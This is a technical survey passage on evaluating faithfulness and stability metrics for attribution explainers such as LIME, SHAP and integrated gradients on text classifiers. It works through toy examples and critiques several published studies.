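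A pruned network is a different model with its own best possible score, and its explanations may be as close to that score as the original model's were to its own. Tropeano and colleagues also found that pruning changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model's probability for the original label fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the largest possible drop when words are removed would shrink by 0.25, even if the explanation stayed the same. Their results show that pruning changes how models respond to missing words, but do not yet show that it makes explanations less faithful.

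Running time may explain the omission. Edin and colleagues expect it to grow in proportion to model size, so a 512-token text that takes ten minutes on BERT would take about 12 hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The computation would still be practical for short sentences.

Prompts also complicate the comparison. Tropeano and colleagues let the explainers rank the words of the instructions together with those of the text. Removing top-ranked words that belong to the instructions can lower the score because the model no longer has a clear task.

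Shilpika and colleagues report a measure they call NAOPC for their six small models. They describe it as the average drop over the deletion steps and mention no upper or lower limit, so it is plain AOPC. That is enough for their main purpose, comparing explainers on the same model, but the figures are not suitable for comparing the six models.

### When the output is text and not a label

For generated answers, Shilpika and colleagues track the log-probability of a fixed response instead of the probability of a label. The log-probability is a sum over the response's tokens, so a drop of 0.1 per token totals 1 for a ten-token answer and 5 for a fifty-token one. Each model wrote its own response, so differences in length would distort a comparison between models. Normalising by the limits would remove the effect of length, because multiplying all the drops by the same number leaves NAOPC unchanged.

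Huang and Chan instead compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the perturbation. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They then divide it by the distance produced by setting the whole input to zeros. This division needs only one extra run of the model, but it corrects less than NAOPC does. Setting the whole input to zeros lowers both $f_1$ and $f_2$ by 1, so dividing by that drop would leave their scores at 0.75 and 0.90.

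They also repair the soft measures, which favour explanations with high attributions overall. Huang and Chan raise all the attributions to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53, and raising them to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. Every explainer then erases the same expected amount, and the ranking of the words doesn't change. An explanation that gives all words the same high value no longer gets a perfect score.

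For commercial models that return only text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, remove whole sentences from the prompt, generate a new answer, and measure how well a chosen sentence of the original answer survives. Sufficiency is how well it survives when only the highlighted prompt sentences remain, and comprehensiveness is how well it survives when they are removed. A good explanation therefore has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of the usual directions.

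An old sentence can count as surviving if the new answer implies it, if the new answer contains a similar sentence, or if it is still probable under the shortened prompt. The choice of definition affects how explainers rank. On biographies that Llama wrote from a list of facts, Rezaee and colleagues found that their own explainer beat simple text matching on implication (a gap of 0.108 between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, against 0.060) but did much worse on probability (0.124 against 0.725).

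However, these figures need checking. For four of the eight methods, switching from Llama to Gemma raises the implication version of sufficiency by exactly 0.180 and the implication version of comprehensiveness by exactly 0.060. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree to three decimal places.

A model may also write the sentence from memory when the relevant facts are missing from the prompt. The probability version allows for this by setting the score to 0 for an empty prompt and 1 for the full one. If the model has memorized the person's biography, though, the two prompts give almost the same probability, and the calculation divides by a number close to zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports similar instability in a score for parts of a network, where a narrow range produced a value of 2.15 on a scale meant to end at 1. Rezaee and colleagues limit scores to the range 0 to 1,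 which hides such cases but doesn't make their scores informative. It would be safer to leave out texts for which the two probabilities are very close and report how many there were.

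## Whether an unstable explanation is the fault of the explainer or the model

Stability tests are meant to evaluate the explainer, but the classifier also affects the result. When a small edit changes which words are highlighted but not the label, many researchers blame the explainer. For example, Sinha and co-workers replaced fewer than 10% of the words in a text on average, saw the rank correlation between explanations drop by more than 20%, and concluded that integrated gradients and LIME are fragile. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that the classifier may have reached the same label in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation would have to change.

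Stability tests assume that similar decisions should have similar explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption. Ju and colleagues don't dispute this assumption, but they deny that two decisions are similar just because they have the same label. A label compresses a long calculation into one of a few values, and a two-label classifier whose calculation was random would still repeat its label half the time.

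A shifting explanation is a problem for the auditors in the Workday study whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A company can replace a bad explainer in an afternoon, while a classifier whose basis for its predictions keeps changing may need retraining.

### Two words that can each carry the label

Suppose a classifier's raw score for "positive" is the largest weight among the words in the text. The weights are 2.0 for "witty", 1.9 for "tender", 1.8 for "clever" and 0 for everything else. The text "a witty and tender film" scores 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.881. Replacing "witty" with "clever" lowers the score only slightly, to 1.9, and the probability to 0.870, but the score now comes from "tender" instead of "witty".

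| Explainer | "witty" | "tender" | "clever", after the edit | "tender", after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The top word changes under all three explainers, and none of them is wrong, which is the case Ju and colleagues have in mind. However, the Shapley values barely move because they credit both words before and after the edit, while the gradient credits only whichever word is currently ahead. So the choice of explainer still matters, and someone who wants to know which words could support the label has good reason to prefer the Shapley values.

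A position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), generalises this point. Its example is a network that detects pneumonia in lung images. After further training, the network is just as accurate, but the explainer highlights different regions. Researchers using only one explainer cannot tell whether the network or the explainer's behaviour has changed. The paper recommends that researchers name the explainer when they claim stability and check the claim with other explainers. If the explanations from several unrelated explainers change together, the classifier is more likely the cause. This evidence is only suggestive, because explainers that share an assumption can also share an error, as Xie found.

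### Watching the classifier change its evidence

To show that classifiers do change which words they rely on, Ju and colleagues needed to see those words without using an explainer. They trained a two-stage model in which an extractor reads the whole text and selects some of the words, about 20% for film-review sentences, and a classifier sees only those words. If the selection changes, the classifier must be using different evidence.

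They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label but made the selected words as different as possible. They scored the overlap between the two selections with F1, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no words, and counted a synonym as the same word as the original. With 10% of the words replaced, the average overlap was 0.32, and the two selections shared no words in 31.8% of the sentences. With 20% replaced, the average overlap fell to 0.18, and the selections shared no words in 50.5% of the sentences.

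Two random selections of a fifth of the words would overlap by about 0.2, so the attack made the model's selections about as different as random ones without changing the label. This is strong evidence that an unchanged label does very little to guarantee similar selections.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers. A model that must either keep or discard each word can abruptly change which words it uses, whereas BERT might shift its reliance gradually. The two-stage model's accuracy was also lower than a typical fine-tuned BERT's, at 85.6%. The search looked for the worst case and placed no limit on how far the probability could move. The experiment shows that a model can change which words it relies on, but not how often this explains the instability that other studies report.

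Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on classifiers trained to resist adversarial edits, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. The first suggestion seems sensible, though the results would apply to a different model from the one in use. The second would not help with redundant words, because predictions based on them can be confident. The toy classifier above was 88% confident, and a review with plenty of praise usually gets a more confident prediction and contains more words that could each support it.

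### Noise from the explainer itself

The sampling noise in LIME and most versions of SHAP makes explanations of the same text differ between runs. The classifier can't cause these differences, so this source of instability is easy to isolate.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn this into a measure. They run an explainer 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of attributions instead of a single number. Then they compute how far the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features overlap:

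$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(u),q(u))\,du}{\int \max(p(u),q(u))\,du}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if the top $k$ features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9. If $k$ is 3, the order of the top three features is reliable, but the order after that may be due to random sampling.

For two bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages that differ by $\Delta$, the distance simplifies to

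$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Reaching 0.9 requires $\Delta$ to be about 2.7 times $\sigma$. In the original toy review, with attributions of 2 for "superb" and 1 for "moving", the order is reliable if the noise has a standard deviation of no more than 0.37. The Shapley values of "witty" and "tender" differ by only 0.1, so there the noise would have to be ten times smaller.

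Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and DiCE on four tables of data, such as patient records and phone prices. SHAP was generally the most stable, and on two of the tables its results were practically identical in every run. They did not test text. A long review has many words with nearly equal attributions, so $k$ would probably be small. The computation is manageable. Repeating LIME 50 times with 500 variants each time takes 25,000 classifier runs per text, but in most of their tests as few as five repetitions gave similar estimates.

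Repeated runs also make it possible to subtract the noise from a stability test. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average explanation of a text over many runs and $V(x)$ the total variance around it. If the runs are independent, the expected squared difference between one run on the original and one on the edited text $\tilde{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\|a(x)-a(\tilde{x})\|^2 = \|\mu(x)-\mu(\tilde{x})\|^2 + V(x) + V(\tilde{x})$$

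Suppose the explanations of a text and its edited version differ by 0.10, and two runs on the same text already differ by 0.08. Then only about 0.02 of the difference comes from the edit. That remainder can still come from either the explainer or the classifier, so reruns only partly determine which is at fault. They don't help at all with occlusion and the plain gradient, which involve no sampling.

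A high $k$ doesn't show that an explainer is faithful. Conti and colleagues point out that an explainer that always returns the same arbitrary but distinct numbers gets the best possible score. An explainer can also have a low $k$ without being bad, because two features may actually matter almost equally.

### The same text, a different training run

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) kept the text fixed and varied the model. They tested four encoders from the BERT and RoBERTa families on financial headlines, two sets of film reviews, and short biographies labelled by profession. Each encoder feeds into two new layers that produce the label. They trained every classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of the new layers. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts.

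They also made an "untrained" version by resetting a trained classifier's last layers to random values. On texts that both models labeled the same, they compared the top 25% of tokens. The table shows the Jaccard overlap, averaged over the 16 combinations of dataset and encoder. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.14.

| Explainer | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
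| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.68 means that about four in five of the top tokens are the same, but this is an average, and the explanations of some sentences differ much more. For example, both versions of BERT labelled a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive, but only two of the gradient's six top tokens were the same. The top tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring" for one version, and "heart" and "suspense" for the other.

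Zafar and colleagues consider this a failure, because models that behave identically should have identical explanations. The premise is right, but these models do not behave identically. They agree on most labels for complete texts, but may differ in their probabilities and on texts with missing words, which SHAP uses. Their gradients can also differ, because these depend on how the output responds to small changes to the input. Some of the difference between SHAP or SmoothGrad explanations could also be sampling noise, since the study reports no reruns on a single model.

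The second column looks worse for the explainers, because a trained model's gradient explanations resemble those of an "untrained" model as closely as those of its twin. But "untrained" overstates what the reset did, since the encoder kept its learned parameters. With random last layers, DistilRoBERTa still classified 80% of the SST-2 sentences correctly. BERT got 21% right, where guessing would give about 50%, so it was separating positive from negative sentences quite well with the labels swapped. The length of a gradient doesn't change when the labels are swapped, so we should expect a high overlap. SHAP's attributions have signs, which may partly explain its lower overlap.

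The explainers also beat a random ranking on the models with randomly reset layers. On SST-2, BERT's label flipped after 26% of the tokens were removed in SHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. Zafar and colleagues treat this as another failed test and recommend reporting a random baseline. The baseline is useful, but a network with random layers is still a function of its input, so a faithful explainer should find the words that change its output, even if that output is meaningless.

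The study does establish that an explanation describes one trained network and not the task. In their work on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues use the term "explanatory multiplicity" for equally accurate models having contradictory attributions for the same input. To address this, they fix the concepts, the meaning of "absent" and the way contributions add up in advance, so that every training run shares them. This removes some of the arbitrary choices, but different runs still produce different parameters and so can produce different attributions. If a lender retrains its model every month, the reasons it gives an applicant could change even if the application and the decision stay the same.

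### How far a removal-based explanation can move

For occlusion, SHAP and similar explainers, there is a theorem that connects the stability of the explanation to that of the model. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input. A small $L$ means a smooth model. For a text with $d$ words, they prove that

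$$\|a(x) - a(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\; \|x - x'\|$$

when a removed feature gets a fixed replacement value or a random value from the data.

For occlusion, each attribution is a difference of two outputs, $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$. If the input moves by a distance $r$, each output changes by at most $Lr$, so each attribution changes by at most $2Lr$. The vector of $d$ attributions therefore changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,Lr$ in Euclidean norm. The Shapley value averages many differences of this kind, so the same bound applies.

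If the replacements instead have to fit the remaining words, $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ measures how quickly the plausible replacements change when the visible words change. The extra term arises because editing a visible word can also change which words fit the gap. More natural replacements therefore weaken the guarantee of stability under edits to the text.

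The theorem largely supports Ju and colleagues. If an exactly computed occlusion or Shapley explanation jumps after a tiny change, the model must be steep somewhere. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of attributions in some sense reduces to that of the model. In experiments on wine data and images, they made Shapley values steadier by changing the model, training networks with weight decay, which penalises large parameters and so tends to lower $L$.

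However, the steep part may lie among the texts with missing words and not near the text that the user submitted. The model can then be steady on every real input while its explanations jump. It is debatable whether that is a fault of the model or of an explainer that relies on incomplete texts.

The limit is also very loose. In the original toy review, $L$ is 2.29 and $d$ is 5, so the theorem allows occlusion's attributions to move by 10.2 per unit, but they can move by at most 2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative. In text, a typo can also split a word into entirely different tokens, which moves the embeddings so far that the theorem allows almost any change in the explanation.

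A companion result for changes to the model shows that if the outputs of two classifiers never differ by more than $\eta$, their attributions for the same text differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\eta$. For a text of $d = 25$ words and $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.1. With fixed replacement values, this requires the outputs to be close on every possible input, including nonsense. With replacements that fit the context, the outputs only have to be close on realistic inputs, so such replacements help when the model changes, although they make explanations less robust to edits of the text.

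In Zafar and colleagues' comparison, therefore, any difference between the exact SHAP explanations must come from the models giving different outputs on some altered text. This also explains why an attack by Slack and colleagues works. They built a classifier that detects altered inputs and sends them to a decoy model, so LIME and SHAP describe the decoy while a second model labels the real inputs.

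### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

If matching labels are too weak a condition, a test can require the outputs to be more similar. Kiourti and colleagues call two inputs similar only if they are close and the raw score of the predicted class differs by at most $\delta$. Their measure is the average distance between the explanations of such inputs, so lower is better.

Kiourti and colleagues worked only with images. For each image, they trained a generator network on about 1,500 copies of it to produce similar-looking variants whose raw score stays within the limit. They compared explainers on well-trained and badly trained networks, for instance with 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy on a set of small photographs. An older stability measure ranked integrated gradients last on the good network and fourth on the bad one. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order on both, which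 they take as a sign that it isolates the explainer from the model.

This does not follow. The measure uses the plain distance between attributions, so an explainer that always gives small values would rank near the top on any network. The experiments also used a loose limit, with $\delta$ set to 5 in the illustrations and to a deliberately high value in the tests. With two labels, a drop of 5 in one raw score can lower a probability from 0.998 to 0.73.

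Even a strict limit on how much the raw score may change would not rule out the model reaching its score in a different way. The limit on probability in Yin and colleagues' stability test does not rule this out either. Replacing "witty" with "clever" changed the raw score by only 0.1.

Looking inside the network might better show whether the explainer or the model is at fault. Conti and colleagues describe a proposal by Agarwal and co-workers to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal representation of the input. That representation could reveal a switch between two redundant words that the output does not show. The result would depend on the layer chosen, and someone who sees only a commercial model's output could not run the test.

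### Requiring the explanation to change

*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* avoids the dispute by using edits that do change the label, so the explanation should change too. It uses Ivankay and colleagues' distance between explanations, which runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for a reversed one, but with a rank correlation that can handle words with no counterpart. A higher distance is better here. An edited text counts only if the classifier is at least 70% confident in the new label, which excludes many texts that barely crossed the decision threshold.

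The table gives the results for BERT on film-review sentences, with comprehensiveness for comparison.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Distance, synonyms | Distance, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

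The paper concludes that the gradient and integrated gradients are not sensitive enough. The gradient's distance may be low only because its attributions have no signs. In the linear toy classifier, a word that contributes 2 to "positive" contributes −2 to "negative". If an edit flips the label and the software explains the new label, signed attributions reverse almost completely, while the gradients' lengths stay the same. LIME's distance would be close to 1 and the gradient's close to 0, although both describe the classifier correctly. The distances well above 0.5 in the table suggest that such reversals occurred.

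A random ranking would score about 0.5, far better than the gradient and almost as well as integrated gradients. The paper presents passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and this example shows why a pass means little. Failing is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the paper assumes, at least for explainers whose scores have no sign.

An explanation that always ranks the words from left to right is perfectly stable but useless. The test does catch this flaw and gives the explanation a score of 0, because the ranking stays the same when the label flips.

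Combining the test with a stability test would therefore exclude both constant and random explanations. But an explainer could still get a perfect score on both tests without examining any words. Suppose it ranks the words from left to right when the label is "positive" and from right to left when it is "negative". Its explanation stays the same as long as the label does, and reverses when the label changes. Removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much the model's output changes would reveal the problem.
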